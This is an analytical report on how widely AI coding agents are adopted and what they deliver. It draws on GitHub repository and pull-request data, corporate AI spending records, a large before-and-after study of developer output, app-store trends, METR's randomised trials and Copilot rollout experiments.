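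The 72% is probably well above the share of all new projects that use agents. A project has to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines within a few months to get into the sample, and agents make that much easier. If just 30% of all new projects used agents, those projects would have to be six times as likely as the others to qualify in order to make up 72% of the sample, because odds of 72 to 28 are six times odds of 30 to 70.

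A sixfold difference is quite possible here. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's finding that new repositories (project folders) with an agent file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Most older projects passed the thresholds before agents existed, so this effect inflates their figure much less.

Many of the new projects are also about AI agents. Their most common topic labels include "ai-agents", "agent-skills" and "claude-code". People who build tools for agents naturally use agents to do it, so a sample with many such people is weaker evidence about whether someone starting an accounting program would use an agent. One developer created 110 repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft did in the same period.

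The gap between new and old projects remains, though, when the comparison is limited to organisations with projects in both samples. Robbes and colleagues list seven, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Across the seven, 62% of new projects had agent files, compared with 22% of older ones. The 62% is imprecise because there were only 122 new projects, but a difference of 40 points is too large to be noise. These organisations are not typical, but enthusiasm for AI among their staff should affect both groups of projects.

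An independent dashboard, Altered Craft's *AI Agent Adoption in Public GitHub Repositories*, shows lower adoption but a similar ratio, with 13.7% adoption in repositories from 2025 and 4.3% in older ones.

Hidden use probably makes the true gap larger. The median supposedly human commit adds 10 lines in older projects and 29 in newer ones. The researchers find it implausible that people suddenly write so much more at a time, and suspect that many of these commits come from agents but aren't marked as such. People may also add code in bigger pieces when they start a new program. Both explanations could be true, and commit sizes alone can't show how much each contributes.

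### The cohort effect

When new projects use agents from the start and older ones adopt them gradually, adoption across all projects lags far behind adoption among new ones. This is a cohort effect, meaning that when a project began has a lasting influence on how people work on it.

Suppose there are 1,000 active projects and 20% of them use agents. Each year, 150 random projects become inactive and 150 new ones replace them. Of the new projects, 90% use agents from the first day. The table shows the share of all active projects that use agents under different assumptions about the older ones.

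| Years from now | If older projects never take up agents | If a quarter of the remaining non-users do so each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 39% | 65% |
| 3 | 47% | 76% |
| 4 | 53% | 83% |
| 5 | 59% | 88% |

Adoption among new projects is 90% throughout. If older projects never adopt agents, it takes more than three years for half of all projects to use them, and someone who looked only at the total might attribute the slow rise to weak tools or reluctant developers.

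The right-hand column is closer to what has happened so far. On the conservative estimates, the share of established projects without a trace fell from 85% in October 2025 to 73.5% in April 2026. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the projects still without a trace would gain one each year. That is not especially slow, but at about two percentage points a month, established projects would need almost two more years to reach the 72% that the newer sample already shows. A project also needs only one trace to count towards these figures.

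Older projects have reasons to adopt agents slowly. Robbes and colleagues cite an observation study in which the main barrier to using an agent well was its lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. A ten-year-old program has a lot of this knowledge, and its reviewers expect things done a certain way. New projects can choose tools that suit agents, much as owners of new factories could plan them around electric motors. Among projects with agent files, the programming language Rust is twice as common in the newer sample as in the older one, while Java is less than a quarter as common. Robbes and colleagues point out that Rust checks code extensively before running it, which gives an agent detailed feedback on its mistakes. Fashion among people who start open-source projects could also explain some of the shift.

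The cohort effect also helps explain why these figures differ from surveys in which most professional developers report using agents every week. A developer can use an agent daily on her own new project while the ten-year-old system she maintains at work contains no trace of one. Much paid programming involves maintaining existing code, so the older sample may better indicate how far agents have spread into ordinary work, though public projects are an imperfect proxy for private company code.

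### Pull requests across GitHub

GitHub, which can see private code as well as public, published its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. EconoTimes reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 started with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Those agent-drafted pull requests totaled 110 million in September, about six times the March number. GitHub linked a pickup in activity around June to better models, wider use of agent tools and more agents running in the cloud, without singling out one cause.

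These figures imply that there were about 108 million pull requests in March, roughly 90 million of them with no detected agent. By September the total was around 260 to 275 million, with no agent detected in 150 to 165 million. People can hardly have written two thirds more pull requests by hand within six months. Likely reasons for the increase include undetected agents and simpler bots that update a project's components. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) likewise describes GitHub's count of detected use as a minimum.

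Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which samples public pull requests, gives a lower agent share of 32.5% through 27 September. In critical open-source projects, AI World found that human-authored contributions rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, probably with help from AI tools, and then fell for two months in a row from March 2026. At that pace, agents would write more pull requests than people within a year, though AI World called this seemingly unrealistic. The cohort effect would slow this shift, since the software that many other programs depend on tends to be old.

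Some of the growth could reflect changes in how agents submit their work. Claude Code's normal routine didn't include pull requests until 29 September 2025, according to Robbes and colleagues. As users adopted the new routine, work previously committed directly to projects would have started to appear in the pull request figures, even if the agents were doing no more work than before.

A 40% share of pull requests also doesn't mean that 40% of developers use agents. If 95 of 100 developers each open four pull requests a month by hand, and the other five each have agents that open 50, agents open 250 of the 630 pull requests, or about 40%, although only 5% of the developers use them. The share can also understate agent use, because a developer who works with an agent all day and commits the results herself may never appear in the count. GitHub's user base isn't a workable denominator either.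 GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) put it at more than 180 million developers, so September's 110 million agent pull requests come to less than one per developer.

The share is an even weaker measure of useful work, because a pull request may fix one typo or add a whole feature, and its reviewers may reject it. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others, so agents aren't just making tiny edits. But bigger pull requests also take longer to review.

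An agent's merge rate depends partly on whether its pull requests are opened before or after the code is revised. Robbes and colleagues cite figures from a tracking site showing that developers merged 87% of Codex's pull requests and 63% of Copilot's in October 2025. Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public, while Codex users tend to finish revising before they open a pull request. Excluding drafts, Copilot's rate was 93%. The same work can therefore count as a failed pull request with Copilot but leave no record with Codex.

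Commits on GitHub rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in a year, but Demirer and colleagues found that commits can rise far more than releases to users.

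## Usage logs and spending records: how much the heaviest users account for

GitHub's counts show 110 million agent pull requests in September, but not how many people were behind them. Billing records are more informative, at least for customers who pay for what they use, and they show that a tiny share of customers accounts for most of the spending. It is much less clear whether everyone else will eventually use agents the way those customers do, or whether they are a different kind of customer.

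### Spending per employee

Ramp, the corporate card company, can calculate how much each of its business customers spends on AI per employee. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) gives the distribution as of June. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of the AI market.

| Ramp customer | AI spending per employee per year | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
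| Median | $136 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | about $7,300 | 54 |
| 99th percentile | almost $90,000 | about 660 |

At the median, a firm of 20 people spends $2,720 a year on AI, enough for eleven subscriptions at $20 a month. That figure probably covers only the customers that pay for AI. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that 50.4% of customers paid in March, so the median across all Ramp customers would have been close to zero.

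In Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's enterprise revenue (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). These firms spend about $7,200 per employee each month. By contrast, the figure at the 90th percentile is $7,300 for a whole year.

High spending per employee doesn't fully explain the 80%. If 100 firms were the same size, and the top one spent $90,000 per employee, the next nine spent $7,300 and the other ninety spent nothing, the top firm would account for 58% of the total. It would need about three times as many employees as each of the others to reach 80%, and more if the others spent realistic amounts. So the top spenders are probably also larger than the average Ramp customer.

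When 1% of customers supply 80% of revenue, a 10% cut by that group reduces the total by 8%, and everyone else has to spend 40% more to make up for it. Roytburg reports that the top group cut its spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Token prices were falling and companies were steering staff towards cheaper models at the time, so these firms did not necessarily use AI less.

### Who Ramp's customers are

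Ramp's customers tend to adopt technology early, and the venture-backed ones, 80% of which paid for AI in March, are an extreme case. Huang and colleagues estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well below $100 per employee a year on AI, and that many of the more technical Fortune 500 companies spend under $2,000. A typical large American company would therefore be in the lower half of the table above.

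Ramp may also miss some of what big companies buy. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that buys Claude this way pays its cloud provider, so a card record might not show the payment as AI spending.

Some of the heaviest spenders are companies whose spending mostly reflects use by their customers rather than their employees. Huang and colleagues place many venture-backed AI companies between the 90th and 99th percentiles, because their products run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. For example, a ten-person start-up that sold a tutoring app to 50,000 students and paid $900,000 a year for the model behind it would spend $90,000 per employee, even if no employee used a coding agent. Most of the use would come from the students, each of whom would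 use very little.

### Anthropic's customers

*Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, draws on Anthropic's share prospectus, as amended in November, which covers customers of every size, including individuals. In the year to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. They made up about three in every ten thousand customers and spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. They averaged $2.2 million each, while the remaining 40 million or so customers averaged about $230, slightly less than a year of Anthropic's $20-a-month plan.

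Spending is very uneven even among the large customers. The prospectus lists more than 1,900 customers spending $1 million or more, including about 250 spending $10 million or more. That leaves about 10,000 customers between $100,000 and $1 million, and 1,650 between $1 million and $10 million. If customers in each band spend about three times its lower limit on average, the two bands bring in roughly $3 billion and $5 billion respectively. That would leave about $18 billion for the top 250, half of everything Anthropic's customers spent that year.

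Concentration among the largest customers, though, seems to be falling. According to Sacra, the five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half.

A customer in these figures is an organisation or an individual subscriber, so a bank and a freelance programmer each count once. If a bank gave all 100,000 of its staff an account and each used $75 worth a month, it would spend $90 million a year and rank among the top 250 customers, although none of its staff would be a heavy user. Inequality between customers is therefore weak evidence of inequality between people.

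### Spending per person

Data on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, are more informative about individual users. Companies that sign up for it online pay from $20 a month for each seat, plus a charge for what its holder uses. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the prospectus shows that users on this plan without Claude Code averaged under $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much. That comes to at most about $1,500 a month.

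The summary above the same article omits the restriction to the top 5% and applies the twentyfold figure to everyone with Claude Code, which can hardly be right. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Huang and colleagues cite, the average is $150 to $250 a month per developer using Claude Code, and only 10% of users spend more than $30 a day. If every user spent $1,500 a month, the average would be six to ten times the documented one. For the top 5%, $1,500 a month is plausible, since it is about $70 per working day.

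The twentyfold gap also compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average user without it. In the documented figures, the average Claude Code user spends at least two to three times as much as the average user without it, and the heaviest Claude Code users spend six to ten times as much as the average one. Most of the gap is therefore between heavy and average Claude Code users. These ratios are rough because the documentation dates from June or earlier and may cover other plans.

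Spending is still less unequal among individual developers than among companies. If 100 developers average $200 a month and the top five spend $1,500 each, those five account for $7,500 of $20,000, or 38%. Spending varies more between companies because some resell what they buy, some are much larger than others, and some have whole departments that have barely started using agents.

The spread is wider inside some companies. Huang and colleagues write that a handful of people at their own firm spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day on AI, while others spend almost nothing. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users. Staff had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person had used about 280 billion, a little under 0.5% of the total. But some employees were competing for titles such as "Token Legend" and had agents do research for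 hours just to use up tokens, so part of the heaviest use was waste.

Spending limits have the opposite effect because they hide how much heavy users would otherwise spend. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most now cap spending on AI. An aerospace manufacturer limited each employee to $250 a month, and some reached the limit in four days. At that pace they would have spent about $1,300 in a month of 21 working days, but the company's records would show $250.

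At many of these companies, by contrast, most employees don't come close to their limits, so the limits can't explain why typical spending is low. A travel-technology company with 1,500 employees spends a little under $10 million a year on AI and gives most employees a default budget of $200 a month. If everyone used that full amount, the total would be $3.6 million a year, so around 60% of the spending must come from people allowed to spend more.

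### What usage logs cover

Spending records leave out anyone who uses AI without paying, even someone who uses a free version for hours a day. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison cites OpenAI's figures for February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers. Subscribers made up 5.6% of weekly users, up from about 4.4% in the summer of 2025.

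Usage logs do record free use, but each company has logs only for its own products. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 Economic Index that Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the population covered, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. A larger share of people in Singapore may use Claude, each user may use it more, or both.

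A later Anthropic study examined seven months of Claude Code sessions. The share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while a larger share went to deploying and running code, analysing data and writing documents. New users bringing different work could produce this shift even if no one's habits changed.

OpenRouter carries many companies' models, so it can compare usage across sellers in a way that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. The records include the model, the number of tokens, the time and whether the request allowed the model to use tools, but not the text itself. To find out what people were doing, the researchers relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts. It processed at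 most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and only from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

OpenRouter's customers differ a lot from Ramp's. Creative role-play was one of the most popular uses of OpenRouter, alongside programming, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models in 2026, according to Roytburg. A share of tokens and a share of businesses aren't directly comparable, but a forecaster would get a very different idea of the market depending on which group they took as typical.

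Sellers' data also misrepresent people who use more than one product. A developer who moves from Claude Code to Codex looks to Anthropic like someone who gave up on agents, and to OpenAI like a newcomer who adapted to them immediately. If she uses both equally, each company records only half her usage. Averages of current users also exclude people who tried an agent once and left, so they overstate how committed the people who originally signed up were as a group.

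### Are heavy users ordinary users seen earlier?

If heavy users are just further along, today's light users should eventually use agents the same way, and spending could grow enormously. Huang and colleagues, who take this view, estimate that coding accounts for over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, and they expect cybersecurity and then office work to repeat what happened in coding. They therefore see the low spending of most large companies as room to grow.

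Many large customers started small. The number spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Anthropic said in February that businesses that begin with a single use of Claude go on to expand. Individual developers often use Claude themselves first and then persuade their employers to buy it, so a $20 subscriber can lead to far more revenue than her own subscription brings in.

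In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. This suggests that lack of programming skill isn't what keeps most accountants, for example, from using coding agents. But the accountants who try Claude Code aren't typical, and they may choose easier tasks.

Lorica doubts that demand from programmers is a good guide to demand from other people. Companies may build more software when it becomes cheaper to produce, but an insurer doesn't get more claims by processing them faster. Suppose an agent cuts the cost of a piece of work by 80%. If a software team responds by commissioning ten times as many small programs, its total cost doubles. If the insurer has the same number of claims as before, its total cost falls by 80%, and spending on the agent has to fit within the remaining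 20%.

This argument is persuasive for work that arrives in fixed amounts, but plenty of office work doesn't. If checking 50 contracts costs what checking five used to, a lawyer may check ones that nobody used to read. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index found more coding in countries with low adoption and a wider variety of uses in countries with high adoption, which slightly supports the expectation that use will broaden. However, this compares different countries at one time, and a high-adoption country like Singapore may never have used AI the way a low-adoption country like Nigeria does now.

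The spending of a start-up that resells a model's output, or of a Meta employee competing for a title, is also a poor guide to what an ordinary office will do. Lorica notes that between 5 and 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers that the company later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms.

Developers who use coding agents lightly seem the most likely to become heavy users, because they do the same kind of work with the same tools as heavy users. There is less reason to expect office workers to do so.

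### Following the same users

Usage data from a single month can't show whether earlier adopters use more because they have had longer to increase their use or because they were keener from the outset. Suppose developers who started in January 2025 use ten million tokens a month by January 2026, while those who have just started use one million. If the newcomers follow the same path, they will use ten million a month by January 2027. If the first group was keener from the outset, the newcomers may still be at one million.

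To tell them apart, researchers need panel data, which follow the same users over time. They would compare people who joined in different months at the same point in their use, such as their seventh month. They would also have to account for new models. If veterans and newcomers both double their use in the month a better model appears, the model is a better explanation than experience.

A panel would also show whether the same customers stay at the top. Ramp found that its biggest spenders' AI costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four. If twelve companies each spent $20,000 in one month of the year and $1,000 in each of the others, and no two had the same expensive month, one company would account for 65% of the spending in any given month, even though each spent $31,000 over the year. Anthropic's customer figures cover a full year, which removes most of this effect.

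The OpenRouter study comes closest to a panel in its analysis of how long users stay with a model. Aubakirova and colleagues found that some early groups of users stayed far longer than later groups. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, because these users found a model that fitted a need they already had. This suggests that early users differ from later ones. But the analysis concerns loyalty to particular models, and someone who leaves for a better model may be using AI more than ever.

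Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing business customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This is strong evidence that companies grow into heavy customers. However, the figure doesn't show whether the growth came from more users or from more use per user, and it excludes individual subscribers.

Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys of American workers show little growth in use per person, from about 5.8 to 6.4 hours a week over two years. Each survey uses a new sample, so light use by newcomers could be masking growth among people who started earlier. About 28% of the weekly users in spring 2026 were additions since 2024. If they averaged three hours and nobody from the original group had stopped, that group's average would have risen by a third, to 7.7 hours, far less than the ninefold increase among Anthropic's business customers.

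## Experiments and before-and-after studies: what adopters gain

Anthropic's existing business customers raised their spending about ninefold in a year, so they evidently think its models are worth paying for, but spending doesn't measure how much more work their developers finish. Threshold theories assume that people adopt a tool once it saves them more than it costs. If that is right, a small or uncertain gain could explain much of the adoption lag.

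### 100,000 developers before and after

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot. For most agents, they dated adoption from a visible event, such as a developer's first commit to a CLAUDE.md file, and measured output for 30 weeks afterward.

Adopters' output might have changed even without an agent, so the study paired each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier. The match had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks. The one-year gap matters because Claude Code and Codex's agent didn't exist in 2024, whereas a developer in 2025 might have used AI without leaving a trace.

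Suppose a developer averages three commits a week before she starts using Claude Code in June 2025, and eight a week by the winter. The developer matched to her averaged three a week both before June 2024 and in the winter that followed. The estimated effect for this pair is five extra commits a week, an increase of 167%.

The table shows the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
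|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |
| Sum | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

The paper's headline figures come from adding up these rows. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three generations of tools, while projects rise by about 50% and releases by 30%. The autocomplete figures describe people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures describe people who started using agents in 2025, so the researchers didn't follow one group of developers through all three generations. The 180% is therefore an estimate of what someone would gain from using all three, assuming the separate gains add up.

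The headline figure is also an average of percentages in which every developer counts equally. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The least active developers gained most in percentage terms. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter, who had averaged fewer than one every two weeks, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 a week. In an alternative calculation in the appendix, the busiest tenth made only 12% more commits, with no detectable change in releases. Total output from these developers must therefore have risen much less than the headline figure.

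The results also differ by tool. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Users of Copilot's interactive agent made 43% more commits but hardly any more releases. Demirer and colleagues can't tell how much of this difference comes from the tools and how much comes from the people who chose them.

Because the study follows the same people over time, it can partly separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits shrank and then levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025. The gain rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November. These developers had already used the tool for months, so the new model is a likelier cause than growing experience. Demirer and colleagues cite similar evidence from Cursor, where users sent agents 44% more messages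 per week after new models came out in late 2025. People who already use an agent seem to take advantage of a better one quickly.

### More apps, but no more use

If developers ship more software, some of it should appear in app stores. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no increase.

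Demirer and colleagues then totaled the use each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads for Android and Chrome. The total didn't rise in any of the three. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

They conclude that the extra apps aren't reaching a meaningful number of users, and they also rule out better matching between users and apps. The second conclusion goes too far. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. More people could be finding an app that suits them, even if they spend no more time on apps overall.

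Three months is also a short time for an unknown app to find users, and people have limited attention for new ones. App stores leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which makes up a large part of professional developers' work. Flat use is therefore good evidence that agents haven't produced a wave of popular new apps, but weak evidence about how valuable they are to a bank or an insurer.

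### Why so little of the extra code ships

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software production as a series of stages. Developers combine lines of code into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to a release. Each stage needs the output of the previous stage plus some new work, such as checking that a change is correct or deciding whether users want it. If an agent triples the amount of code but the same people have no more time to check it, most of the extra code has to wait.

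The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human work, which makes the two strong complements.

A single stage with equal weights shows what that means. Let *X* be the code coming in, *H* the human work available to check and finish it, and *Y* the finished output. With an elasticity of 0.25,

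Y = (0.5X^−3 + 0.5H^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 is the elasticity minus one, divided by the elasticity. When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. If *X* rises to 2.8, matching the 180% rise in commits, and *H* stays at 1, the code term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.023, the sum is 0.523, and *Y* is 1.24. With unlimited code, the code term is zero and *Y* is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26.

| Code, X | Human work, H | Finished output, Y |
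|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.25 | 1.53 |

Doubling the code brings most of the available gain. Once the code has reached 2.8, unlimited additional code would add less than 2% to output, while 25% more human work would add 23%. A team in this position gains much more from a faster way to review changes than from an agent that writes them faster.

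The 26% limit belongs to this example and isn't the paper's estimate for real software. The best fit to the data gives incoming code a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. But the gain then has to pass through five stages. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the fitted model implies these gains further along:

| Stage | Model | Measured |
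|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

In this model, a tool that only writes lines of code could raise releases by at most 9.4%, even if it wrote unlimited code. The increase in code that autocomplete actually brought would already raise them by 9.1%.

When Demirer and colleagues applied the autocomplete model to interactive agents, it accounted for only about a third of the measured gains in files, commits and pull requests. The shortfall makes sense because agents also do some of the work at those stages. The limit on output therefore moves as agents take over more of that work.

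Other evidence also suggests that agents and skilled people complement each other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), cited earlier, examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. For example, an accountant who knows how an invoice should look can give an agent a longer job than someone who has to find out along the way.

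The figure of 0.25 is less certain than the general idea. Demirer and colleagues fitted it to the autocomplete results alone, so it describes a tool from 2022. They also assumed that human work at the later stages stays fixed, although a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. They call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive.

Another problem with the fit is that some of the decline in gains from lines to releases probably comes from how these things are counted. As a check on their method, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging a program with everything it needs to run. Docker adopters changed 183% more lines, made 23% more commits and had 12% more releases, a decline similar to autocomplete's 228%, 36% and 10%.

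Human review isn't always the obstacle either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent pull requests that developers merged in May and June 2026, all in projects owned by organisations or with at least ten stars. No human reviewer took part on GitHub in 44% of them, and the median Codex pull request was merged after 11 minutes. The person who gave the agent its task may have read the code beforehand. Still, some teams have evidently decided to review less, which gets code merged faster but could let in more mistakes.

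### How well the comparison holds up

People choose when to adopt a tool, and someone about to start a big project has a good reason to subscribe that week. Matching on past activity can't remove this bias, because two developers with the same history may have different plans. Docker and GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, give some idea of its size. Adopters of either one had a burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks. At 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, GitHub Pro's effect on commits was too small to distinguish from zero.

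Demirer and colleagues therefore treat Docker's 23% as the most that selection could explain. Subtracting it from the 109% gain in commits with interactive agents still leaves 86%. They don't make the same adjustment for releases, where it matters more. Subtracting Docker's 12% from the 20% gain leaves about 8%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Docker probably helps people release software, so this subtraction is likely to remove too much. Even so, the evidence that agents increase releases is much weaker than the evidence that they increase commits.

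Other features of the release figure could make it too low. The researchers counted how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release in a given week, so a project that already ships every week can't score higher, even if each release contains twice as many improvements. They also had to drop developers with no releases in the weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters and excluded anyone who used an agent to finish and release a first program.

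The study covers only public code. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 show that public traces identified 24% of the people using its autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private projects. The identified users did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study covers most of that work. It misses the other three quarters of users, many of whom presumably write code for an employer.

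The study also doesn't measure quality directly. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates line counts. Demirer and colleagues found that commits didn't get smaller after adoption, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces, though large commits can still contain bad code.

*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) studied software projects that adopted Cursor. Feedbagel's *Cursor AI Adoption Increases Development Velocity Temporarily but Raises Code Quality Issues* reprints its main results. The projects sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checks, and both problems lasted. The researchers found that these problems were major causes of the later slowdown. If the same happens with newer agents, 30 weeks may be too short to judge the gain.

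### METR's trials

A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-selected adopters, and the best-known one found that AI slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the AI evaluation group METR asked 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most developers used Cursor when AI was allowed.

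Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. According to The Next Web, they lost time finding and fixing errors, steering the AI and waiting for it.

That result is now mostly of historical interest, because it covers a few people who knew their projects unusually well, using the tools of February to June 2025. Time per task also becomes a less useful measure once agents can work unattended. For example, a task might take a developer 60 minutes by hand and 70 minutes with an agent. If she spends 40 of those 70 minutes on other work while the agent runs, the task takes only 30 minutes of her own time, and she can finish twice as many in a day.

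METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have changed either group's speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had come to dislike working without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

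A trial could understate the time an agent saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. An agent cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine and a half, saving 27.5% of her time overall. If she holds back the first three, the trial would show a saving of 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which surely discouraged some people. Still, 57 people took part, so The Next Web overstated the problem when it wrote that METR couldn't repeat the study because developers refused to work without AI.

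Developers who turn down $50 an hour to avoid working without an agent must value it, though perhaps because it makes work more pleasant rather than faster. Their reluctance also makes randomised trials harder to run just as agents become more useful. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could instead assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but even more enthusiasts might then refuse to join.

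### When employers offered Copilot

Experiments inside companies also show how many people take up a tool when their employer gives it to them. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 manufacturer. Two of the paper's six authors work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

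In September 2022, Microsoft emailed about half of 1,746 developers to offer them Copilot. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and within two weeks the share had risen to 42.5%. ChatGPT had come out by then and may have raised interest, but the fast response suggests that many had overlooked the first email. By January 2024, 75.6% of the emailed group had tried Copilot, as had 64% of the comparison group, who had gained access in April 2023 without any announcement from the researchers.

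Accenture offered training and asked managers to encourage use of Copilot. Take-up was faster there, but it levelled off at a little over 60% within a couple of months. Across the three companies, about 30 to 40% of developers didn't try Copilot during the experiments. These figures count anyone who used it once as an adopter. Copilot worked inside the editor developers already used, and their employers had approved it, so a lack of permission or difficult installation can't explain much of the delay.

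This supports both families of diffusion theory. Reminders work on people who haven't noticed a tool or got round to trying it, as epidemic models assume, but they do little for people who have decided that the tool isn't worth using. The plateau at Accenture suggests that many people there had decided that.

Among developers who used Copilot because of the offer, completed pull requests rose by about 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. A company's overall gain also depends on how many of its developers use the tool. If users gain 26% and non-users gain nothing, the average developer gains 2% when 8.5% of staff have signed up, 11% at 42.5%, and 20% at 75.6%. Two reminder emails could therefore have increased Microsoft's overall gain more than a considerable improvement in the tool.

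Demirer and colleagues cite this experiment in support of their own estimate for autocomplete. Both studies found that autocomplete helped, but their estimates differ on the same measures. Commits rose by 36% in the GitHub study and 14% in the experiments, while pull requests rose by 11% in the GitHub study and 26% in the experiments. The experimental estimates are too imprecise to show which study is wrong, if either is.

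### Experience and the gain from agents

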